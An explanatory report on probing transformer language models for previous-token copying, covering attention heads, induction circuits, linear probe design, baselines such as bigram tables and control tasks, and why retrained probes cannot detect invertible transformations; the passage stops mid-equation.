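# Testing whether transformers copy earlier tokens into the current token's hidden state

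## What it means for a transformer to copy an earlier token

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes sequences. For every word or word fragment in its input, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates it layer by layer. The vector starts out describing that one fragment, but a few layers later it usually holds information about neighbouring fragments too. Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks compute internally, call it copying when information about the fragment at one position gets into the vector at a later position, most often the next one.

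The usual test is to train a small classifier to predict the earlier token from the later token's hidden state. A high score doesn't establish that the transformer copied the earlier token faithfully. The classifier can also do well when the copy is scrambled, and sometimes when the transformer copied nothing and the earlier token was easy to guess.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The same word can be split differently depending on where it appears. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but can become two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. The fragment "alph" means little without the "R", so it helps the model to have a record of the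 previous token.

An embedding table turns each token into a vector. Write x(t) for the vector at position t. Each layer then applies two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each sublayer adds its output to x(t) instead of replacing it. The vector after any layer is therefore a plain sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out:

x(t) = embedding of token t + all attention outputs at t so far + all MLP outputs at t so far

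This running sum is the residual stream, which many papers call the hidden state or the embedding. Elhage and colleagues avoid "embedding" partly because they believe part of the vector is often reserved for tokens other than the current one, which is the behavior this report examines. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a sublayer adds stays in the sum until a later sublayer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons subtract earlier material in this way. After the last layer, the model multiplies x(t) by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every candidate for token t+1.

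The MLP computes

MLP(x(t)) = W₂ σ(W₁ x(t) + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors and σ is a nonlinear function. It applies the same formula at every position separately, so its output at t depends on x(t) and nothing else. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that modern models apply before each sublayer, also handles one vector at a time.

### What one attention head writes

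An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O. Q and K settle where information comes from. The head compares the "query" Q x(t) with the "key" K x(j) for every position j up to t, and converts the results into attention weights A(t, j) that add up to 1. V and O settle what travels. The head multiplies each x(j) by V, averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by O. With the attention weights given, all of this is linear, so the steps merge into one formula:

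h(t) = Σⱼ A(t, j) · OV · x(j),  with j running from 1 to t

Here h(t) is what the head adds to the residual stream at position t, and the product OV is the head's OV matrix. (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, treat vectors as rows, so the same product appears there with V first.)

Now suppose the head puts all its attention on the previous position, so that A(t, t−1) = 1 and every other weight is zero. The sum collapses to a single term:

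h(t) = OV · x(t−1)

In the cleanest form of previous-token copying, an attention head attends only to the previous token and adds that token's hidden state, transformed by the head's OV matrix, to the current token's hidden state. Researchers call a head that comes close to this a previous-token head. Models can direct attention to the previous position in more than one way, but the calculation is the same for all of them. The head computes new attention weights for each text, while its OV matrix is fixed after training, so in the first layer a given token adds nearly the same vector to the next token's hidden state wherever it occurs.

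"Copy" is a loose word for this. The OV matrix can rotate and stretch the vector, and it also squeezes it: in a model with 768 numbers per position and heads of 64 dimensions, which are common sizes for small models, at most 64 independent directions get through. Nor is attention usually pure. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues take apart, the relevant first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the present token and the one two back. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (invented here for illustration) such a head would write

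OV · (0.7 x(t−1) + 0.2 x(t) + 0.1 x(t−2))

and three tokens would then share the same coordinates. This is linear mixing, and it accounts for much of the trouble in interpreting the tests.

All the tests rely on the fact that only attention moves information between positions in a standard transformer. Before the first attention sublayer, x(t) has received no information from token t−1. A classifier may still predict token t−1 from x(t) better than chance, since "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it is then using the statistics of the text. An MLP or a normalisation step can't move information between positions, but it can re-encode an earlier token that attention has already brought in, perhaps into a form that is much easier to read. If accuracy jumps across an MLP, the MLP made the information easier to read after attention had brought it in.

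In ordinary left-to-right models, the vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026), so information moves between positions only from earlier to later. It can move in stages. One head may carry token t−2 into position t−1, and a head in a later layer may carry it on to t, so it passes through two OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. They often see heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and they suggest that this two-stage movement may be the reason.

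### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict token t−1 from the hidden state x(t). The researcher runs a model on many texts and records x(t) at one chosen place in the network, along with the identity of token t−1. With the model's weights frozen, the researcher then fits a matrix P and a vector b so that the largest entry of P x(t) + b corresponds to token t−1. The final step is to measure the probe's accuracy on new text.

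A linear probe is a stricter test than a probe of unlimited power. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that an unlimited probe measures the mutual information between the vector and the property, which is how far the vector determines the property in any form. The linear restriction also has some relevance to the model, because a later head reads the residual stream through the matrices Q, K and V. Leaving normalisation aside, the head can pick up only what a matrix can extract.

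### Four claims that "the model copies the previous token" can make

The sentence "the model copies the previous token" can stand for any of these, in rising order of strength:

1. Presence: x(t) contains information about the earlier token.
2. Readability: a linear map recovers the earlier token from x(t).
3. Transport: a particular head put the information there, through a map that is the same in every context.
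4. Use: later layers rely on the information, and the output changes without it.

Information about earlier tokens is almost always present in the current token's hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in standard left-to-right transformers two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. The proof assumes random initialisation from a continuous distribution, smooth activation functions and any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps. Under these assumptions, the parameter values that give two prompts the same vector form a set of measure zero, and training almost surely does not reach it. To test this, they compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair within their threshold of one millionth. The closest pair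 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart.

So a change to token t−1 virtually always changes x(t) somehow, once attention has run. That would be true even of a model whose heads spread their attention thinly over the whole text, which nobody would call copying. Nikolaou and colleagues also recover texts exactly, with no errors on 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small. But their algorithm uses the vectors at all positions and works left to right, running candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the stored vector. Reading token t−1 from x(t) alone is a very different task. They also conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the explanation.

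A linear probe measures how readable the earlier token is from the current token's hidden state. Unlike the mere presence of that information, its readability distinguishes between models. However, the probe doesn't identify where the information came from. It may be detecting the output of a previous-token head, a mixture of outputs from several heads, or only a correlation between neighbouring words.

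To show that a head moves information about an earlier token, a researcher has to examine where the head attends across many texts, what its OV matrix does to token embeddings, and whether a probe succeeds on the head's output alone. More than one head can be involved. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) identifies the most typical previous-token head in its model, then finds that many others, some in the same layer, also give the previous token substantial attention. Elhage and colleagues also found it hard to define a copying matrix, because heads in slightly larger models often carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of the words themselves. In GPT-2 Small, on a sentence beginning "When Mary and John went to the store", *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traces a previous-token head that writes at "went" both that the previous token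 is a name and that the name is John. A probe for the exact token and a probe for whether it is a name would both succeed there, but for different reasons.

To establish that a model uses copied information, a researcher must intervene by deleting or altering that information and checking whether the output changes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that shows why probing cannot replace intervention. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i+j, i+j+k and k, and its output is the value of the middle unit. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i+j perfectly from the first unit, but setting that unit to zero leaves the output at 9. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses among the method's main limitations.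 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* would restrict probes to generating hypotheses for causal experiments to confirm.

### Why a model would copy: the induction head

There is a good reason to expect previous-token copying in particular. Take a text in which token A is followed by B, and A later turns up again: A B … A. A sensible guess for the next token is B. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers make this guess with two attention heads in successive layers, the second of which they named an induction head. It works like this:

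- In the first layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends to A and adds OV · x(A). The vector at B now holds B's own embedding plus a mark that amounts to "preceded by A".
- In the second layer, at the second A, the induction head forms a query from A. The key at B's position includes the mark, so query and key match and attention goes to B.
- The induction head's own OV matrix carries B's identity to the second A, where it raises the score of B as the next token.

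The vector at B thus contains both the mark, which steers attention towards that position, and B's embedding, which supplies the content. Studies of in-context regression, where the sequence consists of numerical examples, call the first step token binding because it puts two consecutive items into one vector.

In a sequence A B … A, one attention layer cannot copy B to the second A by matching the two A's, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares, and B and the second A at first share no information, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested this reasoning by changing the architecture so that each head blends the key at every position with the key from the position before, in a learned proportion. This builds in the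 information that a previous-token head normally supplies. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier context to improve their later predictions, which ordinary one-layer models barely do.

Deleting previous-token heads gives similar evidence, with some noise. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight of these heads from Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and top-1 accuracy on synthetic induction sequences fell from 4.05% to zero. Removing a matched random set of heads left accuracy at 4.40%. In OLMoE, another open model, removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but the random control also lowered it to 1.30%, so most of the drop can't be attributed to previous-token heads in particular. The baseline accuracies are also very low.

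Models trained on a different task offer perhaps more persuasive evidence. Masked diffusion models fill in blanks using the text on both sides. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports that small models of this type learn one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head in their first layer. Removing either head shifts the prediction towards the answer the other supports. The models learn to copy from each direction in which a neighbouring token is informative.

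However, induction does not strictly require a copied token. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a second route in GPT-2. An early head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position, and a later head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, which is B. A model can therefore complete A B … A correctly even if B's vector never contained information about A.

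## Setting up the probe: where to read, what to predict and what to compare with

Since a model can complete A B … A without ever placing A in B's vector, researchers have to look for the copy in each model they study. A probing experiment goes through these steps:

1. Pick a probe site, the exact place in the computation where the activations come from.
2. Pick an offset (−1 for the previous token) and decide whether the probe should name the token or reconstruct a vector that stands for it.
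3. Record the activations, fit the probe on one part of the data, tune its settings on a second part and score it on a third.
4. Find out what score the same probe would reach if the model had copied nothing.

### Where to read

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, write a layer's total update to the residual stream as

Δ(t) = a(t) + m(t)

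where a(t) is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and m(t) is the output of its MLP. That gives seven places to read from:

| Probe site | Contents | Where information about token t−1 could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Layer input | x(t) | An earlier layer, or a guess from the current token |
| Value vector | V x(t) | Only what x(t) already held |
| Head output | h(t) | The positions this head attends to, including t itself |
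| Attention-sublayer output | a(t) | Any head in this layer |
| Stream after attention | x(t) + a(t) | This layer's heads or anything earlier |
| MLP output | m(t) | Whatever the stream held after attention, re-encoded |
| Stream after the MLP | x(t) + a(t) + m(t) | Any step so far |

The value vector is useful mainly at the source position, the one the head copies from. A probe that predicts token t−1 from V x(t−1), at offset 0, shows whether the head's V matrix preserves enough information about the token for the head to copy it to another position.

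A probe on the accumulated stream measures whether the previous token is readable at that depth, regardless of which layer copied it there. Suppose the first layer copies token t−1 and nothing later disturbs the copy. The stream probe then scores as well at every later layer as at the first, even though the later layers had no part in the copying. A probe on a(t), m(t) or Δ(t) covers only what the layer being probed wrote.

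A probe can score high on a layer's update even when the layer isn't copying the token from an earlier position. To erase a stored token, a layer has to write the negative of the stored vector, and a linear probe decodes the negative as easily as the original, so a high score can mean that the layer is deleting the token. A head can also attend to its own position and write back what x(t) already held. This test is cleanest on the first layer's head outputs, because x(t) holds nothing from token t−1 before those heads write to it.

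Zhang and colleagues probed Δ(t) for the identity of a visible token, mainly in the Qwen3 models, and found it harder to recover in the middle layers. They take this as a sign that those layers turn token-level information into abstract rules. The probe shows that the middle layers write less about the token's identity, but whatever the early layers wrote may still be in the sum that makes up the stream.

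Reading the attention and MLP outputs separately can also matter. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a five-token string, depending on examples earlier in the sequence. When one of the two tasks dominated early training, the second layer's attention contributed most to the correct answer in the copy-first task, while its MLP contributed most in the copy-last task. Replacing the second layer's attention output with its average cut copy-first accuracy to 2.06% but left copy-last accuracy at 99.1%. A probe on the residual stream after the second layer would probably find the right answer in both tasks without showing which sublayer contributed most to it.

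### Naming a token or reconstructing a vector

For classification, the softmax function turns the probe's scores, P x(t) + b, into probabilities, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss over N examples:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token t−1 | x(t))

The usual result is top-1 accuracy, the share of test positions where the correct token gets the highest score.

For regression, the probe outputs a vector and training minimises the squared distance to a target e(t−1), which might be the embedding of the previous token:

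L = (1/N) Σ ‖P x(t) + b − e(t−1)‖²

Regression is the natural choice when the inputs are vectors of numbers with no vocabulary, as in small models trained on dynamical systems. Researchers compare the regression probe's error with that of a probe that always predicts the average target.

Regression and classification can give different results for the same copy. A head lets only a limited number of directions through, so regression on its output must leave an error if the target vectors vary in more directions than that, but classification may still be perfect. Let p(i) be the compressed vector that the head writes for token i. If row i of the classifier's weight matrix P is p(i) and its bias is −‖p(i)‖²/2, the token with the highest score is the one whose p(i) is nearest to the activation. A linear classifier can therefore identify every token as long as the compressed vectors differ and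 other material in the activation doesn't obscure the differences.

Choosing a regression target also means assuming how the model encodes the information. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and probed them for the digits of the result. One probe predicted each digit as one of ten points spaced around a circle. It failed on models that treat each number as one token, even though these models got about 85% of sums right and a linear classifier could read digits from the same activations. They conclude that these models don't arrange the digits in a circle.

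On the other hand, a regression probe outputs a vector, so a researcher can hold out some tokens entirely and check whether the probe reconstructs them. This test doesn't work with a classifier, which has one row of P per token and can't learn a useful row for a token that never appears as an answer in training. Successful reconstruction would suggest that one linear map works for the whole vocabulary, as it should if a fixed OV matrix did the copying. Zhang and colleagues used a similar split for abstract patterns: they trained a probe to recognise the pattern ABBA in sequences like "cat dog dog cat" and tested it on "oil pig pig oil".

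### Offsets, sample size and rare tokens

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) shows the scale of such an experiment on large language models. They trained linear classifiers on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, whose vocabularies have about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, to predict tokens at offsets from −3 to +1. They read the embeddings, the 32 layers and the final output, so each model needed 170 probes across 34 sites. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, and used a separate 279,000 tokens to choose the settings and 273,000 to test. Each probe took 6 to 8 hours on one GPU, for a total of more than a thousand hours per model.

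The extra offsets serve as checks. At offset 0, the probe predicts the current token, which it should do almost perfectly from the embedding, so a low score there points to a badly trained probe. At offset +1, it predicts the next token, as the model itself is trained to do, and its accuracy should rise with depth. Offsets −2 and −3 show whether the hidden state mainly carries information about the previous token or holds imprecise information about all the nearby tokens.

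Held-out data matters more than usual here because the probes are so large. Llama-2-7b has 4,096 numbers per position, so a classifier over 32,000 tokens has about 131 million weights, roughly 300 for every training example. A regression probe with 4,096 inputs and a constant can normally fit any 4,097 examples exactly, even if the targets are noise. Scoring the probe on new text rules out this kind of memorising, but a probe that has learned which words tend to follow which can still score well, because those patterns also hold in the new text.

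Rare tokens cause the opposite problem, because the probe will fail on many of them even if the model copied them cleanly. With 428,000 training positions and a vocabulary of 128,000, there are only about 3.3 examples per token on average, and most of those are of common tokens. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, avoided this by limiting the answers to the roughly 1,000 words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in their data. Feucht and colleagues kept the full vocabulary, so they had to check whether a difference they found between names and other text arose because the probes had seen fewer names. They counted how often each test sequence occurred in the probes' training data. The median was zero for both names and other text, and the difference remained after they removed the few frequent sequences.

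The start of a text needs separate treatment because many models put a special marker at position 1, so a probe that predicts the previous token always has the same correct answer at position 2. Feucht and colleagues found that their offset −1 probes recovered this marker at high rates. They excluded position 2 when scoring the first tokens of names, since 55% of their test prompts opened with the name.

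### When the current token gives the previous one away

If the current token is "Francisco", the previous one was probably "San". A probe can learn this from the embedding of "Francisco" alone, so it would usually be right even in a model with no attention.

The size of the effect depends on the text. Write p(v) for the frequency of token v and p(u | v) for the chance that u came just before it. The best possible guess from the current token is the u with the highest p(u | v), and its accuracy over the whole text is

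accuracy from guessing = Σ over v of p(v) · max over u of p(u | v)

Tokens like "Francisco" contribute a lot to this sum. A word like "the", which follows thousands of different words, contributes little for its frequency. A stricter test scores the probe only where the usual guess is wrong. If the text reads "Don Francisco" and the probe predicts "Don" rather than the usual "San", it is using information beyond the current token.

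In synthetic data the guess can be perfect. Suppose each sequence consists of vectors that follow the rule

s(t) = W s(t−1)

where W is one fixed orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that WᵀW is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives

Wᵀ s(t) = Wᵀ W s(t−1) = s(t−1)

A linear probe with P = Wᵀ and b = 0 therefore recovers the previous vector from the current input with zero error. The model contributes nothing to this result, since the probe would score just as well on the raw data. The same holds for any invertible W, with P = W⁻¹.

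If a new W is drawn for every sequence, no fixed P works for all of them. A probe that works for one matrix W₁ must have P = W₁ᵀ, provided the vectors point in enough directions to determine P, and a probe that works for a different matrix W₂ must have P = W₂ᵀ. If all rotations are equally likely and the first vector has no preferred direction, even a probe of unlimited power that reads only the current input can do no better than predict the zero vector. Given s(t), the previous vector has the same length but is equally likely to point in any direction, so the zero vector minimizes the expected squared error.

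Because W is redrawn for each sequence, a probe that recovers s(t−1) from a hidden state must be using information that attention brought in. That information might not be a copy of s(t−1), since a deep enough model might estimate W from the earlier vectors and compute s(t−1) by applying Wᵀ to s(t). This seems unlikely in a first layer, where no input to the attention heads combines two consecutive vectors yet.

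### What to compare the score with

The simplest baseline is the same probe applied to the current token's embedding, before any attention. If accuracy is, say, 30% there and 90% on the residual stream after the first attention sublayer, the current token's embedding doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is less reliable after an MLP, which might re-encode "Francisco" so that a linear probe can guess "San" more easily. Accuracy would then rise even though no information had moved between tokens.

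A bigram predictor closes that gap. It is a table that lists the most frequent preceding token for each token, based on a large amount of similar text. The table's accuracy estimates the formula above, and no probe can beat the formula's true value if the hidden state encodes only the current token. Zhang and Bowman used a similar table for grammatical tags, giving each word its most frequent tag. The table got 89.9% of tags right, and a classifier on random, untrained word embeddings got about 90%, so the classifier had in effect learned the table.

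Neither comparison accounts for what a probe could guess from the rest of the context. In "the United States of America", suppose a head at "of" attends two tokens back and copies "United" into the hidden state. A probe could then answer "States" even though no head attended to that token. A fair baseline would be a predictor that sees every token up to t except the one at t−1.

An untrained model, with the same architecture and random weights, shows how much the architecture passes along before any learning. Zhang and Bowman tested this with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. They trained a classifier to name a neighbouring word from a single state, much as today's previous-token probes do. Every trained LSTM did worse than the untrained ones, so being able to read a neighbouring word from an LSTM's state didn't show that the network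 had learned to keep it. Zhang and Bowman also take this result as evidence that the trained networks' better scores on grammatical tags come from real syntactic features, and not just from recognising nearby words.

Transformers probably behave differently here. At the start of training, a head spreads its attention roughly evenly over the earlier positions, so its output is close to an average over them. An exact average shows which tokens occurred but not which came last. A probe on an untrained transformer should therefore do poorly at offset −1, except near the start of a text, where there are few candidates. This prediction rests only on the architecture, so a researcher still has to test the untrained version of the model in question.

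The amount of probe training data changes this comparison. With all the data, Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs reached nearly 94% on part-of-speech tags, about 3 points behind the best trained model. With 1% of the data, they fell to 74.5%, below the most-frequent-tag table's 81.8%. The best trained model still reached almost 95%. A comparison at one sample size can miss such a gap, so reporting several sizes is safer.

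Random-label control tasks measure how much the probe can memorise. The worry, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains it, is that a probe may learn that "walk" is a verb simply by recognising the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from 45, and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity. They tested this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

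| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large MLP could have reached its score largely by memorising words, and even the linear probe memorised a lot.

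For a previous-token probe, the random label has to depend on the current token. The researcher assigns each token v a random "previous token" and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. High accuracy means that the probe can memorize a table from current tokens to labels, so it could also have memorized real bigrams. Basing the random labels on the token at t−1 would spoil the control, because the probe could easily read them from a model that copies the previous token perfectly. Selectivity would then fall in the models that copy best.

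*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into a related difficulty. Its own method appeared to be the least selective of three on the control task, but its other tests suggested the opposite. When the researchers repeated the control task on a model with random weights, accuracy dropped substantially for all three methods, so control accuracy depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task's design because giving each word a fixed label removes all ambiguity and may leave a trivial task unlike language. The objection also applies to bigrams, since most tokens can follow many others. Subtracting control accuracy from real accuracy therefore doesn't give the share due to copying. It is safer to follow Barez and colleagues in reading low selectivity as a sign that the source of the probe's success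 is unknown.

Uniformly random token sequences remove the guessing problem. When each token is drawn independently and with equal probability, neither the current token nor the rest of the context carries any information about the previous token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the best guess is right once in 50,000 tries. Each token is also the answer about equally often, roughly 20 times in a million positions, so no token is rare. The probe should be trained on random sequences too, because a probe trained on ordinary text will have learned bigrams that don't hold there.

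The model was never trained on text made of random tokens. A previous-token head that attends by position will probably work as usual, but a head that responds to particular words, or joins the pieces of a split word, may do something different or nothing. Success on random tokens is therefore strong evidence that the model can copy the previous token into the current token's hidden state, but failure is only weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary text.

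### Probes that solve the task themselves

A powerful probe can also compute the answer from other information in the activation. For example, Baeumel and colleagues studied some four-layer models that received each operand as a single token and produced the result one digit at a time, units first. For 347 + 231 = 578, such a model needs only the 8 when it reaches the equals sign. They probed the stream at the equals sign for all three digits, using 5,000 sums, 4,000 of them for training.

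The linear probe read the units digit, but its accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance at every layer. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 64 units did better than chance on the tens and hundreds after the second and third layers, but not after the fourth. Baeumel and colleagues attribute the better results to the probe itself. The two operands are presumably present at the equals sign by then, and a small MLP can learn to do part of the addition. A linear probe can only add up separate scores for each operand digit, and no such sum picks the right answer for every pair of digits, for the same reason that no linear classifier computes exclusive-or.

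Their reading is plausible, but the gap between the two probes doesn't prove it. The middle layers might have held the later digits in a nonlinear form that the last layer removed. Baeumel and colleagues found a similar gap for the units digit in the models that treat whole numbers as single tokens, and they suggest that a nonlinear representation partly explains it. One way to decide would be to train the same MLP on the embeddings of the two operands, without the model. If it reached the same accuracy, the model would not have needed to compute the later digits. The equivalent test for previous-token copying is to train the MLP probe on the current token's embedding and measure its accuracy.

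The other option is to limit the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang found that small hidden layers, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and less training data could all make MLP probes more selective with little loss on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most common method, didn't do so reliably. A bottleneck of 10 dimensions was enough for 45 tags but may be too narrow for 32,000 tokens. An alternative is to limit the probe's rank to the width of an attention head. If a single 64-dimensional head did the copying, a linear probe of rank 64 should lose little accuracy, and it has less room to store a table of bigrams.

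## What accuracy before and after a matrix multiplication shows

Suppose a linear probe for the previous token scores 95% on an activation, and a newly trained one also scores 95% after the model multiplies that activation by a matrix. The matrix may still have changed every coordinate of the activation, including those that encode the copied token, because training a new linear probe compensates for any invertible matrix.

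### Why a retrained probe can't detect an invertible matrix

Let h be the activation at one probe site and h′ = M h the activation after multiplication by a square matrix M that has an inverse. A probe on h computes the scores P h + b. Give the probe on h′ the weights P M⁻¹ and the same b:

P M⁻¹ h′ + b = P M⁻¹ M h + b = P h + b

Each token's score is the same under both probes on every text, so the probes have the same accuracy, cross-entropy loss and squared error. Conversely, any probe Q on h′ gives the same scores as the probe QM on h. The best accuracy a linear probe can achieve is therefore the same at both sites.

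This is a standard result. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) state it for a matrix plus a constant shift, and *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) notes it for the lowest loss a linear probe can reach. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves a related result for matrices that map into a larger space, provided no two inputs give the same output. A head's O matrix normally meets this condition when it expands 64 numbers to 768, so a probe on the 64 numbers before O can do exactly as well as a probe on the head's full output.

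A more powerful probe doesn't help, because a full quadratic probe can absorb M⁻¹ into its coefficients and an MLP probe can absorb it into its first weight matrix.

A retrained probe can't tell a faithful copy from a scrambled one, but the difference is real. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, without changing the model's behavior. A rotation R turns the OV matrix into R · OV · R⁻¹, so if the head returned some vector unchanged before the rotation, it returns the rotated vector unchanged afterwards. Whether a head writes a token in the same directions as the token's own embedding is therefore a fact about the model and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

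### Why measured accuracy can change anyway

The proof applies to the best possible probe. In practice, researchers use an optimiser to fit a probe to limited data, usually with a penalty on large weights.

The penalty matters because a probe needs larger weights to read a weaker signal. Take a single number s with variance 1, and suppose the activation holds g·s, where g is the gain. A probe with weight w predicts w·g·s, and a ridge penalty adds λw² to its squared error. The best weight is g/(g² + λ), so the share of the variance of s that the probe recovers, known as R², is

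R² = 1 − (λ / (g² + λ))²

With λ = 0.01, R² falls from 0.9999 at a gain of 1 to 0.75 at a gain of 0.1, even though the signal is equally present in both cases. Rotations and reflections don't cause this drop, because they leave P M⁻¹ the same overall size as P.

The invariance fails when the probe is restricted to a few coordinates. Lee and Kondor fitted a quadratic probe limited to 50 terms, then changed the coordinates at random and kept the same 50 terms. R² fell to −18.3, far worse than always predicting the average. A full quadratic probe's scores were almost exactly the same after its coefficients were converted algebraically to the new coordinates.

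The optimiser can also affect a probe's accuracy. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain that gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most, so the result of stopping training early depends on the scale of the input. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) trained a single linear layer to imitate the second MLP in GPT-2. After 3,000 steps of gradient descent, the layer had an R² of about 0.25, while an exact least-squares solution scored 0.95. The variance of the MLP's inputs differed by a factor of about 30 million between the strongest and weakest directions, and gradient descent needed about 50,000 steps to catch up. An undertrained linear probe could fail for the same reason, which would make it look as if information about the token had been lost.

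When a probe trains reliably, changing coordinates barely affects its accuracy. Lee and Kondor took a 29-number summary of hidden states in Pythia-70m, a small open model, applied 20 random changes of coordinates and retrained their probes after each one. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Linear probes averaged 0.969, with a standard deviation of only 0.0008 across coordinate systems. An MLP probe of matched size averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.188, even though it could in principle have compensated for every change.

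Too little data makes the comparison meaningless. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a measure doesn't change when the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix, it gives the same value for every representation that has at least as many dimensions as there are examples and in which the examples are linearly independent. Training accuracy is such a measure, which is another reason to score probes on held-out text.

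Noise is different from all of these, because it lowers even the best probe's score. Suppose the model stores s with gain g and something then adds independent noise with standard deviation σ:

R² = g² / (g² + σ²)

With a gain of 1 and σ = 0.1, R² is 0.99. If the matrix shrinks the signal to a gain of 0.1 before the same noise is added, R² falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. If the noise is added before the matrix, the matrix shrinks both equally and R² stays at 0.99. A transformer adds no random noise when it runs normally, but rounding errors and other sublayers' outputs in the same direction have a similar effect. A nearly singular matrix, which is invertible but shrinks some directions almost to zero, can therefore make information stored in those directions hard to recover.

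These results are derived for a single idealised number, not measured in trained models. They do suggest two easy checks before interpreting a drop in accuracy: refitting the probe with a weaker penalty, and training it until its score stops improving.

### When the matrix loses dimensions

A head's V matrix has no inverse because it turns 768 numbers into 64. Two vectors that differ only in directions that V maps to zero have the same output after multiplication by V, and no later step can distinguish them using the head's output alone.

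This loss hurts regression more than classification. For example, suppose four equally common tokens have the embeddings (1, 4), (2, −4), (3, −4) and (4, 4), and a matrix keeps only the first number. A linear regression probe can reconstruct the first number perfectly, but it can only predict the mean of the second, because the two are uncorrelated. The first number has variance 1.25 and the second has variance 16, so R² is 1.25/17.25, or about 7%. A linear classifier can still identify all four tokens without error from the first number. It can use the nearest-vector rule described earlier and give token k the score k·z − k²/2, where z is the number the matrix kept.

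The same calculation applies to a real head size. If the source vector is isotropic, meaning that it varies equally in all 768 directions with no correlation between them, the best linear reconstruction from the output of a 64-wide head recovers

R² = 64/768 ≈ 8%

A classifier could still identify every token correctly. If 50,000 random token vectors were projected into 64 dimensions, the closest pair would be about half as far apart as a typical pair. That is far enough to tell the tokens apart, unless other information in the activation is strong enough to obscure the differences.

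Both numbers are derived using the isotropic assumption. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the token embeddings lie mostly in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. A head aligned with those dimensions could keep far more than 8% of the variance, and a head aligned with other dimensions could keep less. At most, a head could keep the share of the variance that lies in the 64 directions with the most variance.

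The share of variance a head preserves is also a poor guide to what the model needs. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that keeping just the 8 strongest of 768 dimensions preserved 95% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441.

### When the copy lands on top of the current token

Attention doesn't multiply the current token's vector by a matrix. It adds something to it. The simplest case, with a head that carries the previous vector over unchanged at strength a, is

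h = x(t) + a · x(t−1)

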